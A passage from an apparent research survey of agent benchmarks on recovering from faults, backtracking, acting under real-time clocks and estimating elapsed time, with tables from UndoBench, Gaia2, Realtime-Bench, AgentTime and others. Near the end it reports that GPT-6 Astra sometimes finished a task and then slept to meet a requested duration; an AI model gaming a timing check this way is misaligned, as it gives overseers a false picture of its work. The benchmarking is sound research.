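An agent that cannot do a task at all will also fail it after a fault. To separate the two, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran every task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. They then calculated

$$P(\text{success with the fault}\mid\text{success without it}).$$

The main experiment used two small Llama models and 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. In every faulty run, the change took effect but the confirmation was lost. The agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 runs without faults (84%). In the faulty versions of those 2,406 runs, they succeeded 1,124 times (47%). With software that simply retried up to three times after an error, 53% of all runs produced a duplicate. There was no deadline.

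The 47% average depends more on the services than on the models, so a different selection of workflows would have changed it. With simple retries, five workflows had a recovery rate of exactly 0% and three had exactly 100%. These differences come almost entirely from whether the service blocks or ignores a repeated request. For instance, retrying a customer contract renewal always failed the test, while retrying a software release always passed, because the version-control system refuses to create the same label twice.

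A later experiment by Sah and colleagues with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 supports this reading. They attached keys to every request. The models recovered in 33% of the runs they could otherwise complete when only some services honoured the keys, and in 97%, with no duplicates, when every service did.

The main experiment also rewards agents for never retrying, because the change had always gone through. One method checks for the change before retrying and stops if it cannot tell whether the change happened. It scored 100% on all seven workflows where it could not check, but stopping would leave a payment unmade if the request had never arrived. Li avoids this problem by pairing each run in which the reply is lost with one in which the request never took effect but the agent sees the same timeout.

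Sah and colleagues did move the fault to other points in the work, which gives the best evidence on half-finished changes. They ran the same two newer models on four workflows that a fault could interrupt partway through.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys, where services honour them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
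| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying worked when an action failed before it had changed anything, and the choice of recovery method hardly mattered. When an action failed partway through a change, retrying never worked, because it started the whole operation again on top of the partial changes from the first attempt. Giving each call its own key doesn't help either, since this prevents repeated calls but doesn't repair a half-finished change.

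The 26% comes entirely from one workflow, in which the agent had to start a new version of a cloud service and then direct traffic to it. A lookup showed that the new version was already running, so the software skipped that step and the agent went on to the next. The other three workflows never recovered. In one, the version-control system had left a lock file that blocked further work, and nothing removed it. In another, the available lookup didn't show a partly uploaded file. An agent therefore needs a tool that shows what the interrupted action left behind and another to clean it up.

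These workflows are also short, averaging about 1.5 tool calls in the main experiment's runs without faults and 2.4 in runs with faults. UndoBench tests whether an agent repeats a change safely, but hardly tests whether it can return to a much earlier step.

### Lost progress in Robotouille

In *Robotouille*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) tested agents on longer tasks, preparing sandwiches and burgers in a simulated kitchen. In their random-failure test, a cut ingredient has a 33% chance of becoming uncut, at most once per run. They ran GPT-4o on ten versions of each of six tasks that involve cutting.

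| Task | Steps in the shortest solution | Success without reversals | Success with reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce sandwich | 14 | 80% | 10% |
| Lettuce and tomato sandwich | 24 | 80% | 20% |
| Lettuce and tomato cheeseburger | 36 | 50% | 0% |
| Two chicken sandwiches | 44 | 30% | 10% |
| Two burgers | 63 | 20% | 10% |
| A burger and a sandwich | 57 | 20% | 0% |
| Average of the rows | | 46.7% | 8.3% |
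| Total printed in the paper | | 56% | 1% |

The printed totals do not match the rows. The first equals the sum of the six rows divided by five instead of six. The same mistake would make the second 10%, so the printed 1% may also have a misplaced decimal point. The correct fall is still large, from 28 successes in 60 runs to 5 in 60.

The simulator probably applies the 33% chance repeatedly until a reversal happens, so nearly every run has one. The 33% cannot be the chance that a run contains a reversal, because then two thirds of runs would have none and about 31% of all runs would still have succeeded.

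An action limit makes the result harder to interpret. A run fails if it takes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest solution, which leaves seven spare steps for the lettuce sandwich. If the lettuce needs three cuts, as in the paper's example settings, an agent whose lettuce reverts on the cutting board can cut it again within the limit. If the lettuce is already on the bread, the agent needs nine extra steps, more than the limit allows, to pick it up, carry it to the board, put it down, cut it three times, pick it up again, carry it back and replace it. This is consistent with Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' finding that the successful runs were those in which the reversal came immediately.

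The step limit cannot fully explain the drop in success, because success also fell on the longer tasks, which leave between 12 and 31 spare steps. GPT-4o may have failed to notice the reversal. To save money, the experimenters gave it the current state of the kitchen but only its latest reasoning and action, so it had no record of having cut the lettuce. Repeating the test with a looser limit would show how many agents noticed the problem but ran out of steps. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, and no results on this test have been published for newer ones.

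### Starting from another agent's failed attempt

Letta, a company that develops agents with long-term memory, published *Introducing Recovery-Bench* in 2025. It first had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It then started other agents with the files and settings that the failed attempts had altered, and gave them a record of the failed actions.

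Five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks from a clean start and 11.2% when recovering from failed attempts. GPT-5 ranked first in recovery despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest score from a clean start at 34.8%, ranked third in recovery.

Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, since Letta kept only those that GPT-4o mini had failed, which are probably harder than average. That choice doesn't explain the change in ranking as easily, though the ranking covers only five models. *ContinuityBench*, a later framework, allows a cleaner comparison because it interrupts an agent's work and compares the resumed run with an uninterrupted run of the same task.

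Letta also varied how much the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Agents did best when they received only the altered environment, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. This fits Yang's advice to clear a failed attempt from the model's input before retrying. But clearing the record does not repair the files, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that clearing the history hurts when errors remain in the environment. The records in Recovery-Bench came from a weaker model, so they may have contained more bad reasoning than an agent's own history would.

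*Recovery-Bench* also appeared as a paper at NeurIPS 2025, with the same finding about GPT-5. Letta does not appear to have released a later version or results for newer models. Letta's announcement mentions no limit on time or actions.

### Backtracking under time pressure

These experiments measure almost nothing about how action or time limits affect backtracking. None compares backtracking under tight and loose limits, and none sets a deadline in clock time. Robotouille tests only one action limit, a tight one, and ScrambleToolBench gives only selected examples of agents that backtracked after a window expired.

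*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) offers a rare measure of how quickly agents recover from failed actions. When agents controlled robots directly, they recovered from 31% of failed actions within ten further actions and 32% by the end of the run in one set of tasks, so a limit of ten further actions would have prevented almost no recoveries. In another set, the shares were 25% and 63%, so most recoveries came too late for such a limit. The agents had no reason to hurry, however, and might have acted differently if they had known about a limit.

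For payments, Li proves that a deadline can make a duplicate unavoidable. Suppose the service accepts no keys, and new charges take a time *λ* to appear in its records. If the original request never arrived, an agent that must finish within a time *T* of the timeout has to send it again before *T*. If the request is instead still in progress and takes effect after a delay *δ*, the agent sees exactly the same thing for as long as

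$$\delta > T+\lambda.$$

It therefore sends the request again and causes a duplicate. A shorter deadline makes this more likely, because more delays outlast it.

Li also measured the downsides of waiting. Delays in this test ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. The surrounding software blocked any retry until a set time had passed, then checked again.

| Method | Every change happened exactly once | Average simulated time per run |
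|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted by every service | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

A booking agent with ten minutes left on a hold would have time for the five-minute wait, but it would still often pay twice or leave something undone. With a key, it could retry immediately.

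## Experiments in which the clock runs while the agent thinks

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent could think for an hour before retrying a payment without penalty. Several recent benchmarks instead let time pass while the model responds. Some also run the same tasks with the clock stopped, which helps distinguish agents that choose the wrong action from those that choose the right one too late.

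### Why benchmarks stop the clock

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *System1-Arena* that most benchmarks for web agents, customer support, coding and text games pause the environment while the model decides. The test software is easiest to write this way because it can send the model an observation, wait however long the reply takes, and then work out what happens next.

Pausing also makes results easier to repeat. A model's response time depends on the provider's hardware, the number of other customers and the network, so a score that includes it can change from one day to the next. With the environment paused, the score depends only on which actions the model chose. But a model that answers in half a second then gets the same score as one that takes twenty seconds to make the same choices. This makes long reasoning look better than it would in use, because the extra time doesn't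 lower the score.

### Ways to keep the clock running

The most direct method is to let the environment run in real time while the model responds. This measures what a user would experience, including slow servers and network delays. But researchers cannot tell from the result whether the model reasoned for too long or the provider's servers were busy, and the result applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test.

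In experiments with simulated generation time, the simulator pauses when the model starts to respond, then moves its clock forward by the time the response took. The model's speed still matters, but an outage at the provider no longer ruins a run, although a deployed agent would have to cope with one. Chen and colleagues simplify this further in their real-time tests, where the environment advances by each model's median response time at every decision. The median hides occasional slow responses, such as one that takes thirty seconds, even though these may do the most harm under a deadline.

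A token clock moves forward by a fixed amount for every token the model generates. If the model produces *n* tokens before acting, and the clock allows *κ* tokens per simulated second, the action takes effect after

$$\Delta t=\frac{n}{\kappa}.$$

At 64 tokens per second, a response of 640 tokens takes ten simulated seconds on any hardware. A token clock controls for the speed of the service, but it removes real differences in speed between models. It also leaves out network delays and the time a model needs to read its input. Models divide text into tokens differently, so Wen and colleagues warn that comparing models on a token clock may be unfair. Within one service, tokens are a good stand-in for time. In their runs with DeepSeek's models, total running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token.

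Researchers can also slow the environment without changing the model. At one sixteenth of normal speed, a model that thinks for 16 seconds loses one second of game time. Testing several speeds shows roughly how much faster a model would have to be to keep up at normal speed. However, the results still depend on the provider's response times, and anything the agent has to wait for in the game takes longer.

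### Time-critical tasks in Gaia2

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Its 800 core tasks are divided equally among five abilities: carrying out a series of changes, searching, handling ambiguous requests, adapting to new events and acting on time. Each model attempted every task three times, on a clock that used simulated generation time.

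In one time-critical task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An action may come up to 5 seconds before its target time or 25 seconds after it. If the user wants an immediate reaction to an event, the target is two seconds after the event, so the agent has 27 seconds in all. It may need several model responses in that time to read a message, look something up and act.

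Froger and colleagues ran these tasks both normally and in an "instant" mode, where responses take no simulated time. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 0.0% normally and 34.4% in instant mode, while Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The normal scores show that long reasoning hurts performance. The table compares the time-critical tasks with tasks that require a series of changes but no precise timing.

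| Model | Series of changes | Time-critical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o, a much weaker model, did better on the time-critical tasks than GPT-5 at any setting. Longer reasoning did not hurt Sonnet in the same way. Froger and colleagues found that its thinking version wrote more at each step but took fewer steps, which probably made up for some of the extra time.

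GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the time-critical tasks in instant mode, and slow responses cannot explain those failures. The agent also has to recognize the event the user meant, ignore similar events the designers added as distractions, and wait for the right length of time.

In another test, Froger and colleagues let agents call several tools at once. GPT-5 at low effort took 207 seconds less on average on time-critical tasks, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. An agent can save more than three minutes over a whole task and still miss a 25-second tolerance. Three other model settings gained between 0.8 and 1.5 points. Froger and colleagues conclude that the models' own abilities, such as planning in time, are the main bottleneck. The gains in instant mode count against that conclusion, because only the models' speed changed.

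### Random tool errors in Gaia2

Froger and colleagues also added what they call noise to 160 of the core tasks. Tools failed at random, the input format for some tools changed, and irrelevant events such as spam emails arrived during the task. GPT-5 at high effort scored highest, at 35.4%, and nine of the 14 model settings scored below 20%.

Many of the tasks were hard even without noise, so the 35.4% does not measure the damage the noise did. A separate test with Claude 4 Sonnet gives a better idea. Sonnet completed 31.2% of these tasks without noise, 35.0% with a low level, 23.8% with the default level and 8.1% with a high level. The rise at the low level is probably chance. Compared with the run without noise, Sonnet's successes fell by about a quarter at the default level and about three quarters at the high level. Higher levels added more tool errors and more distracting events, so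 the errors alone may have done less harm than these figures suggest.

GPT-5's score on Gaia2's noise tasks, in which tools can fail, rose with reasoning effort, from 13.1% at minimal to 28.3% at low and 35.4% at high. At that high setting, however, it never finished a time-critical task correctly. A booking agent with an expiring hold and an unreliable payment server faces both problems at once, but Gaia2's noise score does not separate time-critical tasks from the rest.

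### Newer models on slowed and paused games

The models tested in Gaia2 date from 2025 or earlier. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, October 2026) tested newer models on 100 small games. The agent sees screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard. In one game it enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating on-screen keyboard, so a key may have moved by the time the click lands.

Aggarwal and Welleck ran the hardest version of every game at several speeds. GPT-6 Astra gave these results:

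| Speed of the game | Very high reasoning effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 8% |
| 64 times slower | 57% | 42% |
| Paused during responses | 75% | 58% |

At very high effort, Astra solved 17% of games at a quarter of normal speed and 48% at a sixteenth. The extra reasoning raised the share of games solved by one percentage point at normal speed and by 17 percentage points with the game paused.

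Even when the clock ran 64 times slower, Astra stayed 18 points below its paused score. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some games remain difficult as long as anything keeps changing. Slowing the clock may also create a new difficulty, because an event due in ten seconds then takes more than ten minutes, and an agent could use up its allowance while waiting.

GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, improved from 6.0% to 29.8% when the games paused. These scores are averages across all five difficulty levels, so they can't be compared with Astra's scores on the hardest level.

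As a second check, Aggarwal and Welleck built a version of each game with the same goal and controls that did not require quick reactions. Astra solved 66% of these, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57%, compared with 5% of the originals. An open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, struggled even without time pressure, solving 2% of these versions and 1% of the originals.

The games are also hard for people. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 out of 20. The researcher averaged 2.2 minutes per game, compared with 7.2 for Astra.

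### Auctions, ticket sales and games in real time

Two separate benchmarks from 2026 have names that differ only by a hyphen. Realtime-Bench has 50 tasks, 30 of which imitate websites, and RealtimeBench has 180 tasks, all of them games.

The web tasks in *REALTIME-BENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the flight-booking example. For instance, agents had to win an auction without bidding over $3,600, or reserve a cinema seat while other seats were selling. GPT-6 Astra did best in real time. At high reasoning effort, it completed 43% of all tasks on average over three runs, and 36% of tasks in all three, so it was fairly consistent about which tasks it could finish in time.

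Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people, who completed 72% of the games, while the best agent completed 32%. On the web tasks, people completed 7% and Astra completed 52%. Tang and colleagues think people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, although participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. Whatever the reason, results from fast games overstate how much slow responses hurt an agent that fills in forms against a countdown.

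Six of the models also ran with the environment paused and with a clock of 64 tokens per second. The table shows two of them, with real-time scores averaged over three runs.

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused | Token clock | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 25% |

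The token clock shows how much of the loss comes from the length of the model's output. At high effort, Opus 5 lost 40 points to output length alone. At low effort, Gemini lost only 6 points on the token clock but 33 in real time, so most of its delay must have come from something other than output length, such as reading the screenshots or waiting for the network. Shorter reasoning could help Opus, but a faster connection or smaller screenshots would probably do more for Gemini at low effort.

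Tang and colleagues then varied the token clock's speed at low effort. Kimi K3 completed 24% of tasks at 64 tokens per second, 58% at 128 and 60% when generating tokens took no time. Doubling the speed nearly eliminated the drop in completed tasks, which suggests that many answers at 64 tokens per second had been only slightly late.

### Reasoning effort in real time

Higher reasoning effort helped all six models when the environment was paused. Tang and colleagues describe its effect in real time as mixed, and they cite Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as a model that improved, from 6% to 8%. Those figures match its first run, but over all three runs it averaged 13% at low effort and 11% at high effort.

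The three-run averages are less mixed. Higher effort lowered the score of six of the nine models that Tang and colleagues tested at both settings. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most, falling from 18% to 11%. The other three gained at most 1.3 points, less than one task out of 50. Higher effort had helped a great deal in ScrambleToolBench, where the limits counted only actions. An engineer should therefore choose the reasoning setting by testing under the kind of limit the agent will face in use.

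Cutting off a model's reasoning when time runs out works badly. Wen and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, in games scored from 0 to 1. R1 scored 0.01, while DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.39. R1 chose useful actions mainly when it finished reasoning in time. When the software cut it off, there was usually no action to carry out.

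### Fast and slow models together

Wen and colleagues designed AgileThinker to combine the benefits of both models. They tested it in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner who acts independently. The game moves on after a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000, and uses a default action if the agent hasn't chosen one by then.

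AgileThinker runs R1 and V3 in parallel. R1 plans several moves ahead from a snapshot of the game and keeps reasoning while the game moves on. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the next action. The snapshot may be out of date by then, but R1's advice often still applies. For example, R1 may have found that the nearest food lies in a dead end.

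As the games became harder, the score of V3 alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. As the time per step shrank, the score of R1 alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

The advantage held in real time, though it varied by game:

| Game | V3 alone | R1 alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
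| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The game in this real-time test advanced only one step every six minutes, so a ten-minute hold on a flight would expire before the second step ended. AgileThinker generates more text than a single model in the same time, so some of its gain may come from the extra computation. The main experiments used only DeepSeek models, partly because V3 has to read R1's reasoning and several large providers do not release their models' reasoning.

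The division of time also needs tuning. V3 did best with about 5,000 tokens per step in the road game and about 2,000 in the other two. With only 500, it had too little time to use R1's advice.

### Teaching a fast model between games

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealtimeBench (spelled without a hyphen). It covers six types of game, including Tetris, Snake and Mario, and gives agents written descriptions instead of images. Scores measure progress towards a reference target of 100, so they are not success rates.

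Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which rates a list of options and writes no text. When the games paused while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

Even a response that took less than a second could be too slow. In one game of Snake, the model chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the board. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the snake turned, it was one square further down, and it soon hit an obstacle.

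However, some models responded quickly and still played poorly. All ten decision models in the comparison answered in under a second, but their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. Chen and colleagues found a similar spread in longer tasks. Three models that answer without written reasoning each chose correctly in 67.8% of single recorded steps, but they completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of whole tasks. The completion rates may have differed so much because a wrong choice in a whole task changes every situation that follows.

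Pan and colleagues developed a training method called Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI) to improve Jev without slowing it down. Jev first plays a set of practice games. GPT-6.1-sol then studies the failures, goes back to saved moments and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed. It uses the results to write short rules, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev tries the rules at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. Jev keeps the new rules only if they raise its score on a separate set of games. GPT-6.1-sol takes no part in the final test.

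Two rounds raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Pan and colleagues also ran one-round versions that left out parts of the practice:

| Practice before adopting the rules | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No new rules | 13.51 |
| None | 13.08 |
| GPT-6.1-sol only | 14.14 |
| Jev only | 13.07 |
| Both | 19.35 |

Rules written only from records of failure did not help on average. Rules clearly helped only after the slow model had tested alternatives and the fast model had tried to follow the rules at full speed. The versions received different amounts of practice, which may explain part of the difference.

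The rules also helped three other models that had no part in writing them. One of these, StartLux 4B, rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of that gain came from a single obstacle game.

TORSI needs an environment that researchers can save and reset. For example, a booking agent could rehearse on a test copy of an airline's system but could not replay a real sale.

A slow model can also write a program that acts for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, it solved 31% of the hardest games at normal speed, up from 9%. In the rotating keyboard game, its script located each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Code helped less in the versions that did not require quick reactions, where success rose from 66% to 74%. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the programs R1 wrote did well only in the road game. Such programs work best when the agent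 can predict what it will have to react to.

### Late decisions and bad decisions

Comparing the same tasks with the clock running and stopped gives a rough measure of how many failures come from lateness. If success rises from *a* to *b* when the clock stops, the share of failures that disappears is

$$\frac{b-a}{1-a}.$$

| Model and test | Clock running | Clock stopped | Share of failures that disappears |
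|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Gaia2 time-critical tasks | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5 (high), Gaia2 time-critical tasks | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Gym-Anything-RT, all levels | 6% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra (very high), Gym-Anything-RT, hardest level | 9% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high), Realtime-Bench | 11% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high), Realtime-Bench | 25% | 70% | 60% |
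| Claude Opus 5 (high), Realtime-Bench | 13% | 70% | 66% |

These comparisons suggest that the strongest recent models failed mainly because they acted too late. Most failures of Luna and the two 2025 models remained after the clock stopped, so bad decisions were the larger problem. Faster hardware would help Astra far more than Luna. Even Astra and Opus 5 failed at least a quarter of the tasks with unlimited time to think, and greater speed would not fix those failures.

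The shares probably overstate the effect of lateness somewhat, because stopping the clock also makes a changing scene easier to follow. Aggarwal and Welleck found that pausing raised Luna's success rate from 20.4% to 31.4% in the versions that involved reasoning about changes over time but did not require quick reactions.

To look for causes more directly, Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read the records of failed real-time runs and choose one main cause for each. Of the 2,326 runs it classified, it attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 16% to misusing the interface, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to losing track of a change. Another 21% were unfinished runs with no clearer cause, some of them due to slow servers.

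The 19% is much lower than the shares in the table, partly because the instructions did not allow Astra to count slow servers as excessive reasoning. A late response can also cause a failure that looks like a bad decision, as when the snake turned left one square too late.

In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, kept rechecking its coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds. In a web task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an order update then reopened one. The model received the new screen, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise on sale. Tang and colleagues classify this as a failure to keep track of a changing environment.

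## Whether agents track the time left, and what a late answer is worth

If a flight hold expires in ten minutes, an agent must know that in order to decide whether to wait, try another payment method or give up. A language model has no internal clock, so it must get the time from the surrounding software, work it out from clues or guess.

### Negotiating without a clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested agents that had a time limit but no clock. Two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, one as hiring manager and the other as candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, such as salary and start date, and each had a private table of what every option was worth.

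The two agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to reach a deal. To imitate speech, the simulator deducted time for each message at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this rule. In the control condition, they learned the total limit once, at the start. In the other condition, every message also came with the number of seconds left. The table shows how often they reached a deal, averaged over the three limits, with 100 negotiations per limit.

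| Model | Told the limit once | Told the time left each turn | Average messages, told once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4% | 32% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 27% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31% | 32% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0% | 3% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 |
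| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1% | 3.2 |

The last six rows give little evidence about whether agents track time, because those agents exchanged too few messages to settle seven issues. Some reasoned for too long. GPT-5.1 instead wrote messages that were too long, averaging 216 words, or 86 seconds of simulated speech. When it could see the countdown, they still averaged 202 words.

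### Strategy and knowledge of the time

GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated well when Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the seconds. It reached a deal at least 98% of the time, even with only five messages. Under the time limit, its pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average, which was more than they needed for a deal, yet they reached one only 4% of the time. Neither poor negotiating nor slow responses can explain that result.

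In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the agents forgot the time limit, so one condition repeated the total at every turn without giving the time left. The other was that the agents never tried to keep track, so another condition told them to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. Each row compares one of these instructions with runs collected in the same period.

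| Model | Added instruction | Told the limit once | With the instruction | Told the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimate the time | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimate the time | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | Estimate the time | 16% | 14% | 35% |

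Forgetting the limit explains little of the deficit. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently estimate the time well enough to act on it, but didn't do so until told to. GPT-4.1 seems to have needed information about the time as well as an instruction to consider it, since a countdown helped it more than its own estimates did. Estimating the time could make GPT-5-mini perform much worse. When the simulator stopped counting time for speech, the model closed at least 95% of deals without the instruction to estimate the time and 21% to 60% with it.

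In another test, GPT-5.1-chat-latest saw a message at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. It made more deals with this message than with the countdown, even though the message didn't include the time left. The model's main weakness was therefore failing to adapt its strategy as time ran out. Engineers can't just copy the message, however, because it is the same with an hour left as with a minute left.

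Agents can also have the time but fail to use it when calling tools. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents call a tool again when their earlier data may be out of date, and finds that they keep misjudging this even when they have timestamps.

### Estimates of the agent's own running time

A countdown is of limited use to an agent that doesn't know how long its next step will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text. The median estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. The other two, both small open models, usually guessed too low.

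The models also did no better than chance at saying which of two tasks would take longer on 26 pairs that Garikaparthi chose to defeat simple rules of thumb, but they were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs. An agent can therefore often tell which of two routes is quicker without knowing whether it can finish either before the deadline.

Garikaparthi also ran six longer tasks with tools and describes the models' time predictions as 5 to 10 times off. That description fits five of GPT-5's six tasks but none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o ran for about ten minutes on four of the tasks, and its predictions for those were within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual time. Its estimates afterwards were 30 seconds or less.

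Newer models still overestimate how long they will run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and compared each agent's forecast with its running time in a separate run with no time limit. It also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

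| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error of a forecast | On time when asked to work for a set period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 4% |

Overestimates can make an agent give up too soon. If a booking agent had ten minutes left and expected to need 15, Sol's median forecast, it might hand the job to a clerk when it could have finished in six.

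Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. Given 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. Astra was punctual partly because it sometimes waited. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then slept.

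The agents did much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, as long as the record contained timestamps. Sol was typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, mostly because of short questions. An agent's ability to estimate time thus depends heavily on what the software writes into its input, and adding a clock reading to every tool result takes little effort.

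### Why multiplying averages overstates the value of slow answers

An agent that does know the time may still have to choose between a quick answer and a better one that could come too late. Barazandeh and colleagues show why multiplying each kind of answer's on-time rate by its average quality can be the wrong way to compare them when a fallback action replaces every late answer.

Let *T* be 1 if an answer arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v* be its gain over the fallback. A late answer delivers no gain, so the average delivered value is E[*Tv*]. Multiplying the averages gives E[*T*]E[*v*] instead. By the definition of covariance, the prediction is too high by

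$$B=\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[v]-\mathbb{E}[Tv]=-\operatorname{Cov}(T,v).$$

If a share *t* of answers arrives in time, the average gain of all answers is $t\,v_{\text{on}}+(1-t)\,v_{\text{late}}$, while the delivered gain is only $t\,v_{\text{on}}$. Substituting these gives

$$B=t(1-t)\left(v_{\text{late}}-v_{\text{on}}\right).$$

These formulas assume that all answers are valid. If some are not, *B* has to be multiplied by the share that are.

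Suppose that half of the answers arrive in time and that the average gain is 0.2. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.1 for the delivered gain. But if the model takes longest on the cases where its answer helps most, on-time answers might gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The delivered gain is then half of 0.05, or 0.025. This is 0.075 below the estimate, which matches the formula's 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3.

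The error disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable, or if the answers are all late or all on time. For a given difference in value, the error is largest when half of the answers are late.

### Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in a simulated laboratory

Barazandeh and colleagues tested this on decisions to accept or reject a sample of optical fibre or quantum dots after a few noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample earns about 1 point, accepting a bad one loses about 1, and rejecting, which is the fallback, earns about 0. Because the simulation's probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate the exact expected value of every choice.

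Claude Haiku 5.5 answered either directly or in a thinking mode, where it decides how much to reason before answering. In a test without deadlines, thinking reduced the average loss from wrong choices from 0.268 to 0.057. About 70% of that improvement came from not asking for more measurements or adjustments when Haiku should have accepted the sample. The prompt gave the cutoff and the length of each step, but Haiku had to work out for itself that no time was left for further work. Without thinking, it often failed to do so.

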